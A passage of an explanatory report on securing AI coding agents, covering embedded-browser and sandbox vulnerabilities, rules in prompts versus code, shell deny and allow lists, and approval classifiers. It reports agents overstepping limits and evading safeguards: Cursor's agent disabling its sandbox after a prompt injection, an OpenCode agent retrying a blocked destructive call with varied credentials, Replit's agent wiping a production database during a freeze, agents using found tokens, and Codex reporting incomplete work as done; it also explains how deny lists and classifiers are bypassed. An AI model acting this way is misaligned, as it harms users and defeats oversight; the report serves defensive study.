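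The other two products failed on the last two of these parts. In Copilot, a page could tell the application its own address, and the application checked only that the text looked like a web address. A fake sign-in page could therefore appear under GitHub's address, and the agent received the same false information. In Cursor, a page could give the agent hidden instructions, and the agent ran a command after a single keypress from the developer. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command at first, but the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. The attack depended on the model and did not always work, but the sandbox's off switch was evidently another route from the model to the machine.

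The vendors reacted very differently. The table combines Help Net Security's account with KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026), from a German site about AI:

| Product | Report | Vendor's response | State at the end of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 27 July | No reply to the researchers; OpenAI told the news site The Register that it knew of the problem and was working on it | Not fixed |
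| VS Code | 10 September | Microsoft declined the report because of its workspace trust prompt | Not fixed |
| Claude Desktop | 23 July | Anthropic declined the report, but accepted an equivalent one that another company filed a day later | No fix announced |
| Cursor | 10 September | No reply | Fixed on 1 October, without an advisory |
| GitHub Copilot | None before the fix | GitHub repaired the fault independently | Fixed on 13 October |

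Microsoft and Anthropic argued, as vendors had already done in response to Mindgard, that a developer who trusts a folder accepts what its contents do. But both companies had restricted local pages to the project folder, which would have been pointless if trust in the project already covered the whole disk. Their products did not enforce this limit consistently, whether or not the fault counts as a vulnerability. Anthropic gave opposite answers to two equivalent reports, which suggests that the people who assessed them did not share a definition of the boundary.

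Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, argues that the trust prompt gives no protection in practice because everyone accepts it, since an agent is unusable in an untrusted project. KIberblick points out that the study is also advertising for Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, but finds its technical details well documented. For products without a fix, KIberblick advises developers not to open a stranger's local pages in the embedded browser, which restricts such pages much less tightly than an ordinary browser does.

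Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes old faults returning in full browsers with built-in agents, as they have in embedded browsers. Makers of ordinary browsers have spent decades closing such gaps, and a vendor that changes the browser's rules for an agent has to check again which of those protections still apply.

### When one shared check fails

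The obvious remedy for the gaps caused by scattered code is to write each check once and send every route through it. Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in small virtual machines, took this approach with passwords and other credentials. A proxy outside the virtual machine holds the developer's API keys, the secret codes that give access to paid services, and attaches the right key to each outgoing request without exposing it to the agent. A single implementation covers 13 services, including Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub.

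Peyton Kennedy found a flaw in that implementation and published it on 30 November 2026 in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*. The flaw involved agent kits, which are packaged configurations that developers can get from third parties. When a developer approved a kit, Docker recorded which internet addresses could receive each key. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* explains that on later runs the software checked only that the developer had approved the service and no longer compared the destination with the record. Someone who changed the kit after approval could therefore make the proxy send a real key to their own server without escaping the virtual machine.

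The developer saw no new prompt. The log recorded an ordinary permitted connection but not that the proxy had attached a key, so a normal-looking log does not prove that no key left the machine. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises users to review the approvals they have given and to replace their keys if they notice suspicious activity. Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a test key, and PCQuest notes that the findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

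The flaw had been present since version 0.43.0 and exposed all 13 integrations. Docker fixed them all together in version 0.55.0 on 30 November, which enforces the approved destinations and treats an approval without a destination as no approval. With 13 separate implementations, Docker might have had to find and fix the same mistake up to 13 times.

Suppose again that each implementation has a 2% chance of being wrong. If 13 services each have their own independent implementation, the chance that at least one is exposed is 23%, and usually only one or two would be affected. If they all share one implementation, the chance is 2%, but a failure exposes every service. The expected number of exposed services is 0.26 in both cases.

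Whether shared checks are better depends on whether each additional gap adds to the damage. The 12 routes in a coding agent mostly lead to the same files on the same machine, so an attacker who can read a saved password through the browser gains little from being able to read it through the file editor too. The priority is therefore to have no gap at all, and shared checks are clearly better. Docker's 13 integrations protect 13 different keys, and each additional key an attacker gets is a further loss. Sharing still makes a failure less likely and easier to repair, but a developer who uses many services has more to lose if one happens. Keys with narrow permissions and spending limits reduce that loss under either design.

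Layers that look independent can also fail together if they get their rules from the same place. In September 2026 Anthropic fixed a fault in which Claude Code discarded file rules whose paths contained certain ordinary punctuation. The shell sandbox ignored those rules too, so the agent could write to folders that the user had marked as read-only. A table would have shown a path check for the file editor and a separate sandbox for the shell, but one mistake in handling the rule disabled both. Each cell should therefore also record where the enforcing component gets its rules.

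A shared component does not remove the need for an inventory, because it has its own routes. Docker Sandboxes let users limit which internet addresses an agent could contact, but OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) records that the limit covered web traffic and not domain name lookups, which can also carry data out. Vulners' *CVE-2026-12539* describes another flaw, in which Docker restricted one type of network message when it created a network but did not reapply the restriction after a restart. For a sandbox, the rows of the table are therefore network protocols and events such as start-up and restart, and each needs the same test as a tool in the harness.

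## Deciding which rules go in the prompt and which in code

An inventory of routes helps only with rules that code can check. Developers also want agents to follow rules such as "fix the code, not the test", which no path check or sandbox can enforce, so they write these rules into the prompt. For each rule, someone has to decide whether to put it in the prompt, enforce it in code or do both.

### What each kind of rule can express

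An instruction in the prompt can express a purpose. If a developer tells an agent to leave customer data alone, the model can apply that to a file format or tool the developer never thought of, and it can recognise a reasonable exception. But the instruction works only to the extent that the model follows it.

Where it applies, a rule in code produces the same result for the same input, whatever the model has read. But it checks only the form of an action, such as a tool's name, a command's text, a path or a network address. According to Rashidi, a permission rule determines whether an action is allowed in general, not whether the user wants it at that moment.

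Most of the security rules that developers write don't fit the controls their product offers. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files, in which developers keep standing instructions for Claude Code. Only 4.4% of the security rules that Yan's search found had a built-in control, such as a deny rule or a sandbox setting, that covered the whole rule. With looser definitions of a match, the share rose to about 16%. A deny rule can fully enforce "do not run rails credentials", for example. The near misses fell into four groups:

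- **Conditions.** "Publish only when cutting a release" has no equivalent, because a deny rule would block every publication and an ask rule would interrupt every one.
- **Content.** "Never commit secrets" depends on what a commit contains, and permission rules don't read that.
- **Meaning or system state.** A rule may let a program read a certain database field but never write to it, which a file path cannot express.
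- **Data flow.** A rule may let only calls to the language model leave the network. A list of permitted addresses doesn't express that.

Yan counted only controls that need no programming, so the figure understates what code can do. For example, a team can scan each commit for secrets. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a tool that turns instruction files into checks. The tool intercepts commands while the agent runs, analyses the structure of the source code and uses a model to judge only the architectural rules that this analysis cannot settle. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) reports that agents reached 88.3% compliance with these checks, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt.

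Even a rule that code can check may be too coarse. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 97 tasks in banking, travel, team chat and office work. Its tool presents a defence with thousands of tool calls that a task doesn't need and records which ones the defence would allow, giving more weight to calls that could do more harm. A list that named only the tools each task needed still left 36% of this unnecessary access open. A list that also fixed the exact arguments left 0.2% open, but it was derived from the benchmark's own solutions, and a developer has no such solutions before the work starts.

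One compromise is to let a model draft the rules for each task and have code enforce them. Sharma and colleagues tested several defences of this kind. Progent, which narrows what it allows as results come in, left 10% of the unnecessary access open without reducing the number of tasks the agent completed. AC4A left 11% open but cut the share of tasks completed from 86% to 51%. Because the results differ this much, a team would have to test such a defence on its own work before relying on it.

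### How reliably agents follow written rules

A well-known failure of a written rule happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, declared a code freeze while building a product with Replit's coding agent. The Japanese IT site @IT reports that Lemkin told the agent 11 times in plain language not to change anything. The agent still recreated the database tables as a fix, destroying more than 1,200 records in the production database. It could do this because it still had write access. A freeze is one of the easier rules to enforce in code, because someone can withdraw that access until the freeze ends.

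*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 290 misuse reports reviewed by the YoloFS project. In 56 reports, the agent did not follow an explicit instruction. Of those, the agent ignored the instruction in 38. In 28, the instruction had dropped out of the prompt because the harness had compacted a long session, replacing earlier conversation with a shorter version to save space. Some reports involved both problems.

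A better model may ignore fewer rules, but no model can follow a rule that is missing from its input. The harness can restore standing instructions after each compaction. A rule the user typed halfway through a conversation is probably easier to lose, so anything important should go in the instruction file.

These reports cannot show how often agents break written rules, because nobody knows how many sessions went well, and people seldom post about those. Controlled tests are better for that. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents harmless tasks in settings where they could easily do too much. In one, the agent had to tidy a folder that contained both rubbish and the only copy of some production passwords. The researchers wrote two versions of each of 76 tasks, identical except that one included a statement of what the user had authorised. They ran both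 in Claude Code with three models and counted the runs in which the agent took an out-of-scope action:

| Model in Claude Code | Scope stated | Scope not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |

The often-quoted rise from 0.0% to 17.1% therefore applies only to GLM-4.6. The other two models improved by a similar amount when the prompt stated the scope, but still overstepped occasionally. In a larger set of tasks that also varied the style of the request and other details, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Results on the small set also varied with the random seed. MiniMax's overstepping rate without the scope statement was 21.1% with one seed and 6.6% with another. When people rechecked 50 runs, they found that about a quarter of those the automatic judge had flagged were false alarms.

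The choice of harness affected overstepping more than the statement of scope did. On the 500 tasks of the main benchmark, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness. The OpenHands overstepping rates exclude runs that timed out. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenHands asking before it continues. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than Claude Code, 74.8% against 69.9%.

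A single sentence can also steer agents strongly. Dhuri cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of their choices. After the researchers added one sentence to correct this, the share of choices that matched the current code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. But the effect of a written rule varies with its wording, the model and the harness, so a developer cannot assume that a rule that worked in one setup will work in another.

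### One rules file and a gate

In October 2026, Dhuri, an independent researcher, tested a written rules file alongside enforcement in code on Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, an open-source agent that ran a DeepSeek model. Dhuri registered the hypotheses and deposited the analysis code before the main run, and switched off all approval prompts so they could not hide the file's effect.

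The first part covered ordinary programming in up to 20 small web applications. Each agent worked without a rules file, with a 278-word file of coding and security rules, and with a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri found no real bugs of the kinds studied in any of the three conditions, so this part could not show whether the coding and security rules prevent them.

Dhuri's study did show that a written rule can make an agent's results worse. Codex passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without the rules file and 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 points. The file required a unique key for any operation a client might retry, such as a payment, so that a repeated request would have no second effect. It also required agents to implement exactly what the task asked. Codex required the key even where the task hadn't mentioned one, and hidden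 tests failed because they sent no key. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex passed its own tests and reported the task complete, although it had failed more than half of the hidden tests. Codex's reading was defensible. Dhuri had not planned the clash between the two rules, which Codex resolved differently from the other three agents.

The second part tested four boundaries with Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, because Dhuri's credit for Gemini had run out:

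- An approved web address refuses a request, but an older address marked "do not use" would accept it.
- The agent's access token doesn't work, but a more powerful token and a destructive administrator function are within reach.
- Text that the agent reads during the task tells it to send its token to another address.
- A project file recommends a software package that the task doesn't need.

For this part, the rules file also contained a rule about the relevant boundary. At the first three boundaries, Dhuri could place a filter, called the gate, between the agent and an imitation web service. The gate checked network requests, whereas a command gate checks shell commands. It contained no model. It compared each request with a fixed list, and blocked and logged the forbidden ones.

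Dhuri meant to run the no-file and rules-file arms both with and without the gate. Because of an error in the script, they ran only behind it, and only the neutral-file arm ran without it. At these three boundaries, the results were:

| Arm | Runs | Runs with a forbidden request | Runs in which one reached the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file, gate | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| Rules file, gate | 45 | 2 | 0 |
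| Neutral file, no gate | 45 | 7 | 7 |

The service itself refused the request in three of the seven runs without the gate. OpenCode made all five attempts with the gate in place and accounted for six of the seven runs without it. The experiment cannot show whether OpenCode's harness or the DeepSeek model was responsible.

Dhuri attributes the zeros in the last column to the gate and the low number of attempts to the agents. The gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests, which came from five runs. The other 85 gated runs had no forbidden requests to block, so they provide little evidence of how well the gate works. In six of those 85, the gate had removed the planted instruction before the agent could read it, so they provide no evidence of restraint either. In the other 79, the agent could have made a forbidden request and did not. The package boundary had no gate, so the agents' restraint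 was the only protection. An agent added the package in one of the 15 runs with the neutral file and in none of the 30 runs with the rules file or no file.

No forbidden request succeeded in 90 runs, but the gate did not stop 90 attacks, because there were only three attempts in one arm and two in the other. That difference is too small to show whether the rules file reduced attempts. Each arm had 15 runs per boundary, fewer than the 20 that Dhuri had set as the minimum for a verdict. Even zero crossings in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 20%.

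The rules file seems to have helped with one behaviour, but five runs are very few. In all five runs without a file, and in four of five with the neutral file, OpenCode used a powerful token it had found. The rules file told agents never to use a credential they had not received for the task. With that file, no such token reached the service, although the gate had to block one attempt.

Dhuri advises teams to use the file to describe what they want and to enforce boundaries outside the model. The gate worked because Dhuri could list the forbidden requests in advance. It would not have stopped a harmful request that was missing from the list.

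### How prompts and checks affect each other

Someone who writes a rule in a prompt may not realise that no control enforces it. A mistake in code usually produces an error message or a failed test, but a sentence in an instruction file produces no such feedback. Yan found that no common rule word, such as "never" or "must", reliably distinguished rules with a matching control from those without one. Yan proposes that products show which control enforces each rule and mark the other rules as advice. Until they do, a team can add these labels by hand and check them whenever the settings change.

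The opposite problem is a check that the prompt doesn't mention. The agent learns of it only through a refusal, which may look like any other error. Trying another way is often the right response to an error, such as using another download server when one is down. After a refusal, the same habit leads the agent to look for a way around the rule. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent could get around a rule through the shell because limits on the built-in tools didn't cover it. Deny lists for shell commands have similar gaps.

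However, agents don't always keep trying. In Dhuri's runs without a rules file, nothing in the prompt mentioned the gate, and the three runs that made a forbidden request each made only one. Describing the limits in the prompt, as Codex does, should still reduce failed attempts.

A refusal message becomes part of the model's input, so it also acts as a written instruction. According to @IT, when Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the message steers the agent towards another method, and if the agent persists, the product asks the user. This works well if the agent chose a bad method for a legitimate purpose, but it could encourage a workaround if the purpose itself is forbidden. When the sandbox blocks a command, some harnesses offer to rerun it outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers push users to switch the sandbox off.

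In Dhuri's study, agents usually accepted a refusal. When the approved address refused their requests, they stopped and reported it in all 30 gated runs, although one tried the forbidden address first. In one OpenCode run, however, the agent sent six more requests after the gate blocked its call to the destructive function, varying the request type and the credentials. It also listed the running processes, which included the gate. The rules file required a second person to confirm such a call, and the agent cited this rule in its final message, after all seven attempts had failed.

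The refusal message this agent received named the gate but didn't explain what was forbidden or what to do next. Dhuri used only one message, so it is unknown whether a better one would have stopped the run. A sensible message would name the forbidden effect, state that achieving it by other means is also forbidden, and tell the agent to ask a person or, in a headless run, to stop and report. The harness can also end the session after a few refusals, which works even if the model ignores the message.

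Finally, an approval classifier may treat the user's text as permission. Anthropic hasn't published the source code of auto mode's classifier, so Sharma and colleagues tested it inside Claude Code. They used an instruction in the system prompt to make the agent propose a particular call, then recorded the classifier's decision. When they moved the instruction to the user's message, the classifier allowed every call they presented.

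This is partly what a user would want, since someone who asks for a folder to be deleted has already given permission and needn't be asked again. But text the agent receives as the user's may come from someone else. A developer may paste in an error message, or an automated build may insert a stranger's problem report into the prompt. An outsider's sentence could then count as consent and disable the check meant to stop it. Messages relayed from other sessions posed the same risk until Anthropic's change in June 2026.

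Sharma and colleagues made this comparison to validate their method and don't report how many calls it covered. The tasks did not involve programming, and the instruction asked for the exact call, so a vaguer one might not have worked. With the instruction in the system prompt, the classifier blocked many calls but still left 30% of the unnecessary access open, compared with 8% to 13% for the other four defences in their main comparison. The safest design is to record where each piece of text came from, accept consent only from what the user typed, and apply deny rules in code before the classifier runs, so that no wording can override them.

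### Choosing a place for each rule

A rule belongs in code if the harness has the information to decide each case and the check would not block much legitimate work. It has to stay in the prompt if deciding requires understanding the task. If breaking such a rule even once would be unacceptable, the developer should remove the agent's access to whatever the rule protects. For example, a read-only database account reliably blocks writes, which Lemkin's 11 instructions could not do.

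Many rules need to be in both the prompt and the code, because the code blocks the action and the prompt saves the agent from attempting it. The two versions then need the same wording and scope. If the prompt allows publishing for releases but a deny rule blocks all publishing, the agent will follow its instructions on release day, be refused and perhaps look for a way around the block. If the prompt forbids all publishing but the deny rule covers only one publishing command, the rule looks fully enforced when it is not. A team can avoid both problems by changing the prompt and the deny rule together and having the same person review them.

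| Kind of rule | Example | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access the task never needs | No production passwords during a test run | Code only: remove the access | The agent cannot misuse what it cannot reach |
| Who may give permission | Only the user's own messages count as consent | Code only | A model cannot reliably tell who wrote a text |
| An effect that is always forbidden | No changes outside the workspace | Both | Code can check it, and the sentence prevents wasted attempts |
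| A temporary ban | No changes to production during a freeze | Both: withdraw write access and announce the freeze | The agent may lose or ignore the announcement |
| An action that needs consent each time | Commit and push only when asked | Both: an ask rule and a sentence | Code can hold the action until someone answers |
| Forbidden content | Never commit secrets | Both: a custom scanner and a sentence | Built-in rules don't read content, and a scanner can miss unfamiliar secrets |
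| Structure of the software | One module must not use another's database code | Written, plus code analysis where the team has it | Permission rules do not represent modules |
| Scope of the task | Change only what the request requires | Written only, with a sandbox to limit the damage | The answer depends on what the user meant |
| Quality of the work | Fix the code, not the test | Written only, with review afterwards | A good change and a bad one can have the same form |

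## Restricting shell commands with allow and deny lists

A rule that should be enforced in code is usually written as an entry in a list. Most coding agents have lists for shell commands, and adding an entry takes one line. A deny rule blocks the commands it matches, an allow rule lets them run without approval, and an ask rule refers them to an approver. Products differ in how they handle commands that match no rule. Claude Code's manual mode prompts the user unless the command is in a built-in set of read-only commands, whereas OpenCode's default policy lets shell commands run.

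### Which rule wins

Rules often overlap. If a developer writes an ask rule for all Git commands and an allow rule for Git commits, a commit proposed by the agent matches both. The table shows the result in six products, based on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, OpenAI's *Rules*, Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, Docker's *Permissions*, OpenCode's *Permissions* and Google's *Policy engine*.

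| Product | How it settles a conflict | Result for the commit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Checks deny rules, then ask, then allow | Needs approval |
| Codex | Applies the strictest matching rule | Needs approval |
| VS Code | A rule that requires approval beats one that waives it | Needs approval |
| Docker's agent software | Checks deny rules, then allow, then ask | Runs |
| OpenCode | Applies the last matching rule | Depends on the order in the file |
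| Gemini CLI | Applies the matching rule with the highest priority number | Depends on the numbers |

A team that uses two of these products can't safely copy its rules from one to the other. Mistakes are less dangerous in the first three, because a new allow rule never cancels a stricter one, but this also means that a stricter rule can't have exceptions. In Claude Code, a developer who wants to be asked before every Git command except commits has to write ask rules for all the others. OpenCode's order permits exceptions, but a broad allow rule at the end of the file cancels every restriction above it. An organisation can guard against this with separate policies, which OpenCode applies after the rules and which can only tighten the result.

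The same setting can also have different effects. In VS Code, a rule with the value "false" requires approval for a command but doesn't ban it. In some sessions, VS Code approves read-only or sandboxed commands before it checks the rules. Gemini CLI treats an ask rule as a refusal when nobody is present, whereas Li notes that OpenCode treats it as an approval in headless runs.

Deny rules are usually the most dependable of the three. According to Anthropic, they block calls in every permission mode of Claude Code, including the one that skips prompts. GitHub gives them precedence in Copilot's command-line agent even when the user has allowed all tools. But other parts of a product can override them. If a Claude Code user has neither an organisation's managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login, an installed mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. Li found a related fault in Qwen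 Code. Its built-in check correctly referred certain nested commands for approval, but a user's allow rule for the outer command then cancelled that decision.

### A rule tests the form of a command

Even with a clear order of precedence, a list can only judge what its rules match. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, give a formal account of why this leaves gaps. They define a rule *r* as a yes-or-no test on a command *c* and its arguments *a*. A deny list *L* blocks the command if any of its rules matches:

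*L* blocks (*c*, *a*) when *r*(*c*, *a*) is true for at least one *r* in *L*.

Products that compare prefixes, wildcards or more complex patterns all examine a command's text, but harm depends on the command's effect. Chen and Lin define an operation *o* as a change in the machine's state from *s* to *s*′ = *o*(*s*), such as the deletion of a file or the appearance of its contents on the screen. Many commands can perform the same operation. A list fully blocks an operation only if it blocks every combination of command and arguments that performs it on that machine, since anyone who wants the effect can use a combination the list misses. Installing a new program can make a list incomplete even if nobody has edited the list.

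One project's deny list had six rules, each blocking a common program from displaying environment variable files, where developers often keep passwords. The list omitted the system's standard programs for copying and comparing files, which can display the same contents in normal use.

A gate can parse a command before checking it, so that the rules are matched against something closer to what the command does. Claude Code splits a chain of commands into its parts and applies deny and ask rules to each, including nested commands. It strips certain wrappers, such as a program that only sets a time limit, and applies the rules to the command inside. It also applies deny rules more broadly than allow rules. If a path goes through a symbolic link, a deny rule applies when either the link or its target matches, but an allow rule applies only when both match.

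These measures have limits. Claude Code's fixed set of wrappers leaves out tools that set up a development environment and then run a command in it. Anthropic warns that an allow rule for such a tool permits any command run through it. Codex splits only simple chains. If a script contains variables, wildcards or redirection, Codex applies its rules to the script as a whole, so a ban on a program inside it doesn't match. Only the sandbox and the approval settings then restrict the script.

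### How complete real deny lists are

Chen and Lin collected 1,709 deny lists, with 13,332 rules, from public projects on GitHub. Of these, 1,000 were for Claude Code, 573 for OpenCode and 136 for Codex. They had to establish which operations each list was meant to block, and which programs on a standard Debian Linux system could still perform them. Their tool, ShellSieve, works in four steps:

1. A language model receives a program's documentation and proposes file operations that the program could perform on its own with suitable arguments. ShellSieve does this both for the programs that the lists block and for the others on the system.
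2. ShellSieve runs each proposal in a sandbox and checks the effect. To test for reading, it plants a file with a marker in it and looks for the marker in the output.
3. If the effect doesn't appear, the model receives the error message and can revise the proposal, up to five times.
4. ShellSieve compares the operations that each list blocks in at least one form with the operations that unlisted programs can perform.

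Because of the second step, a program counts as a gap only if it produced the effect. The evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model fees, so either a team or an attacker could afford to test the team's list this way.

The study covered seven operations on files. Of the lists that blocked an operation in some form, between 69.0% and 98.6%, depending on the operation, missed at least one command that could perform it. The problem was common with all three agents and at every level of project popularity. Lists from the most popular projects were less often incomplete for four of the seven operations, but only 11 lists came from those projects.

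Repairing a list by adding the missing commands would take a lot of work:

| Operation | Average number of commands to add |
|---|---|
| Read a file | 217 |
| Create a file | 98 |
| Write to a file | 97 |
| Delete a file | 54 |
| Copy a file | 39 |
| Change a file's owner or group | 11 |
| Change a file's permissions | 3 |

Closing every gap in a deny list would mean adding 180 commands on average and 603 in the worst case. This average is lower than the average for closing only the gaps that allow reading, because not every list tries to block reading. The repaired list would also ban programs that the agent needs for ordinary work.

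Chen and Lin regard their figures as minimums, since a language model won't generate every possible command. However, they had to infer each author's intent, and assumed that a list blocking one way of performing an operation was meant to block every way. An author who bans the forced deletion of whole folders but lets the agent delete single files could therefore count as having left a gap. The study is strong evidence that deny lists rarely block an operation completely, but weaker evidence that their authors made mistakes.

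The study tested three explanations for the gaps and confirmed two. The first is ignorance. Programs that rank lower in Debian's survey of software use were more likely to be missing from the lists, except among programs for deletion, where popularity made almost no difference. The second is versatility, meaning that people leave a program off their list because they need it for something else. Programs that could perform several operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for programs that could perform only one. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that anyone left programs off deliberately, because a program that can do more has more ways to get past a list.

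Chen and Lin rejected the third explanation, that list writers miss programs whose abilities are hidden. They compared each program with a short community-written help page that lists its most common uses. The program was a gap in 40.1% of cases when the page mentioned the operation, and in 5.7% when it did not. Many programs in the second group presumably can't perform the operation, which lowers the 5.7% figure. Even so, everyday documentation described what many of the missing commands could do.

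### Two faults of allow lists

An allow list reverses the default, so the agent has to ask before using any program that isn't listed. If the list's author forgets a program, the result is an interruption rather than a lost file. But allow lists have their own faults, and Li's work on command gates distinguishes two of them.

One problem is that the gate and the shell parse each command separately. The gate parses the text to find out which programs it would start, then passes the original text to the shell. If their interpretations differ, the shell runs something other than what the gate approved. Li found such a difference in an open-source parser that both Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI use. For certain input, the gate identified one harmless command where the shell ran two, so even an explicit deny rule had no effect on the second. Li reported the fault to the makers in November 2026 and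 has withheld the details while they repair it. VS Code parses commands for the zsh and fish shells with the grammar of Bash, which is a documented source of similar errors.

A gate can reduce this risk by requiring approval for any command it cannot fully parse. Claude Code does this, and also requires approval for any command longer than 10,000 characters. But this helps only if the parser detects the problem, and it did not detect the fault that Li found. A more thorough fix is to execute the parsed version directly, without the shell, as Li's gate, ShellPlan, does.

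The other fault is that an approved program can do something its name doesn't suggest, even when the gate and the shell parse the command identically. Li found this fault, described earlier, in all eight gates. It arose through arguments that name an output file, options that run another program, and environment variables set on the same line.

A better parser doesn't fix this, because the commands were already parsed correctly. An early version of ShellPlan still approved 32 of Li's 55 test cases, until Li specified which arguments each program could take. Banning dangerous arguments one at a time has the same problem as a deny list. Mistral Vibe has 15 hand-written checks for particular programs, yet it approved 20 of the same 55 cases.

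Patterns meant to permit only safe arguments are also unreliable if they compare plain text. Anthropic calls them "fragile" and gives the example of a rule intended to let a download program contact only GitHub. The rule doesn't match if an option comes before the address or the address uses a different protocol. When an allow rule fails to match, the usual result is an unnecessary approval request, but a deny rule that failed in the same way would let the command through.

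In some products, an allow rule also exempts a command from the sandbox, so the sandbox can't contain the damage if the permitted program is more harmful than it looked. OpenAI defines "allow" in Codex as permission to run outside the sandbox without asking. Li found that this applied even when the user had started the session in read-only sandbox mode. Cursor also exempts commands on its allow list from sandbox restrictions.

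### What users allow

These faults affect carefully written lists, but many users allow far more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a shell allow rule by hand, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which run whatever code they receive. Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule essentially equivalent in practice.

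Anthropic doesn't say whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule allowed almost anything. If they are shares of rule writers, about half of them did, or 24% of all users. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval as the default, but even on the lower reading, a very large number of lists were ineffective.

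A developer whose tests run through an interpreter may have to approve slightly different commands all day, and might add a rule with a wildcard after the interpreter's name to avoid this. Products can encourage broad rules too. When Codex asks for approval, it may propose a rule that covers future commands that start the same way, and OpenAI advises users to review the proposal carefully.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the user's rules apply first and the remaining tool calls go to the approval classifier. An allow rule for an interpreter would let nearly any action skip the classifier, so auto mode ignores such rules but keeps narrower ones. It doesn't change the settings file, so the broad rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Someone who has used auto mode for months may have forgotten about the broad rules, so they are worth deleting.

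Claude Code identifies overly broad rules using a separate list of programs that can run arbitrary code. Chen and Lin worked out the contents of that list by experiment. It included common interpreters, shells and the script-running commands of package managers. It left out a text-processing program that comes with every Unix-like system and can start a shell, so an allow rule for that program still let commands skip the classifier. Chen and Lin reported the gap to Anthropic, which was still reviewing it when they published. The vendor's security engineers had left the same kind of gap as the people who wrote the lists on GitHub.

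### Choosing a list and using it well

Someone who sets up a coding agent has four basic choices:

| Choice | What can get through | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deny list | Any harmful command that the author didn't list | Few interruptions, but constant maintenance |
| Allow list by program | Harmful uses of permitted programs; commands that the gate misreads | An approval request for every unlisted program |
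| Allow list by program and argument | Mistakes in the description of safe arguments; commands that the gate misreads | Someone has to study each program, and more harmless commands need approval |
| No shell | Nothing by this route, though others remain | The agent cannot run tests or builds unless it has a separate tool for them |

Li's measurements suggest that a stricter gate refers more harmless commands to the user. Under the same read-only policy, Codex's gate approved only 2 of 316 commands that were not read-only, but referred 23% of 161 harmless commands to the user. Qwen Code approved 53 of the 316 and referred only 2% of the harmless commands. Frequent requests also push users towards the broad rules in Anthropic's figures.

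Removing the shell is the most reliable choice when the task permits it. The read-only review described earlier doesn't need a shell, since the agent can read and search files with other tools. Removing only the editing tools isn't enough, because an agent can still change files through the shell, as OpenCode's "explore" agent can.

An agent that has to run tests needs either the shell or a dedicated test tool. The most sensible allow list for the shell contains a few exact commands, such as the one that starts the project's tests. Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends allowlist mode for a small set of trusted actions that the agent repeats. Because the tests can contain any code, the developer also needs a sandbox that the allow rule doesn't switch off.

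Deny lists are still worth having as protection against accidents. Chen and Lin assume an attacker who knows the list and can dictate the agent's commands. This is realistic for an attack because many projects publish their lists with their code. But an agent that misunderstands a request will probably use the most common command for the job, which is also the one a deny list is most likely to include. Chen and Lin did not measure how often agents' mistakes involve unlisted commands, so the strength of this protection is unknown. It is weaker after a refusal, when the agent may try another command for the same purpose.

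Microsoft describes automatic approval of terminal commands in VS Code as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", and recommends a sandbox or container wherever prompt injection is a concern. Lists are still useful in such a setup. Allow rules let the agent run familiar commands without asking the user, and ask rules make it ask before an action such as publishing a package.

A list also needs testing, because a rule with no effect looks the same as one that works. Google warns that Gemini CLI currently ignores policies stored in a project's own folder. Codex lets authors attach examples of commands that each rule should and should not match, and it checks them whenever it loads the rules. It also has a command that shows which rules apply to a given input. Authors should include near misses among their examples, such as the same program with its options in a different order,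 since a rule can easily fail to match these.

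## Confining the agent with the operating system

A sandbox acts while a program is running, so unlike a command gate, it doesn't have to predict a command's effects. To open a file or contact another computer, a program has to make a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel can check the file or address in the request against the limits on that process and refuse the request if they don't allow it.

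NVIDIA's main reason for setting limits at the operating-system level is that they also cover every program a command starts. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) mentions agents that got around a ban on Git by using its programming interface from a Python script. A gate that looks for Git commands would miss that script, but a sandbox that keeps Git's records read-only would stop it from changing them.

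### Linux, macOS and Windows

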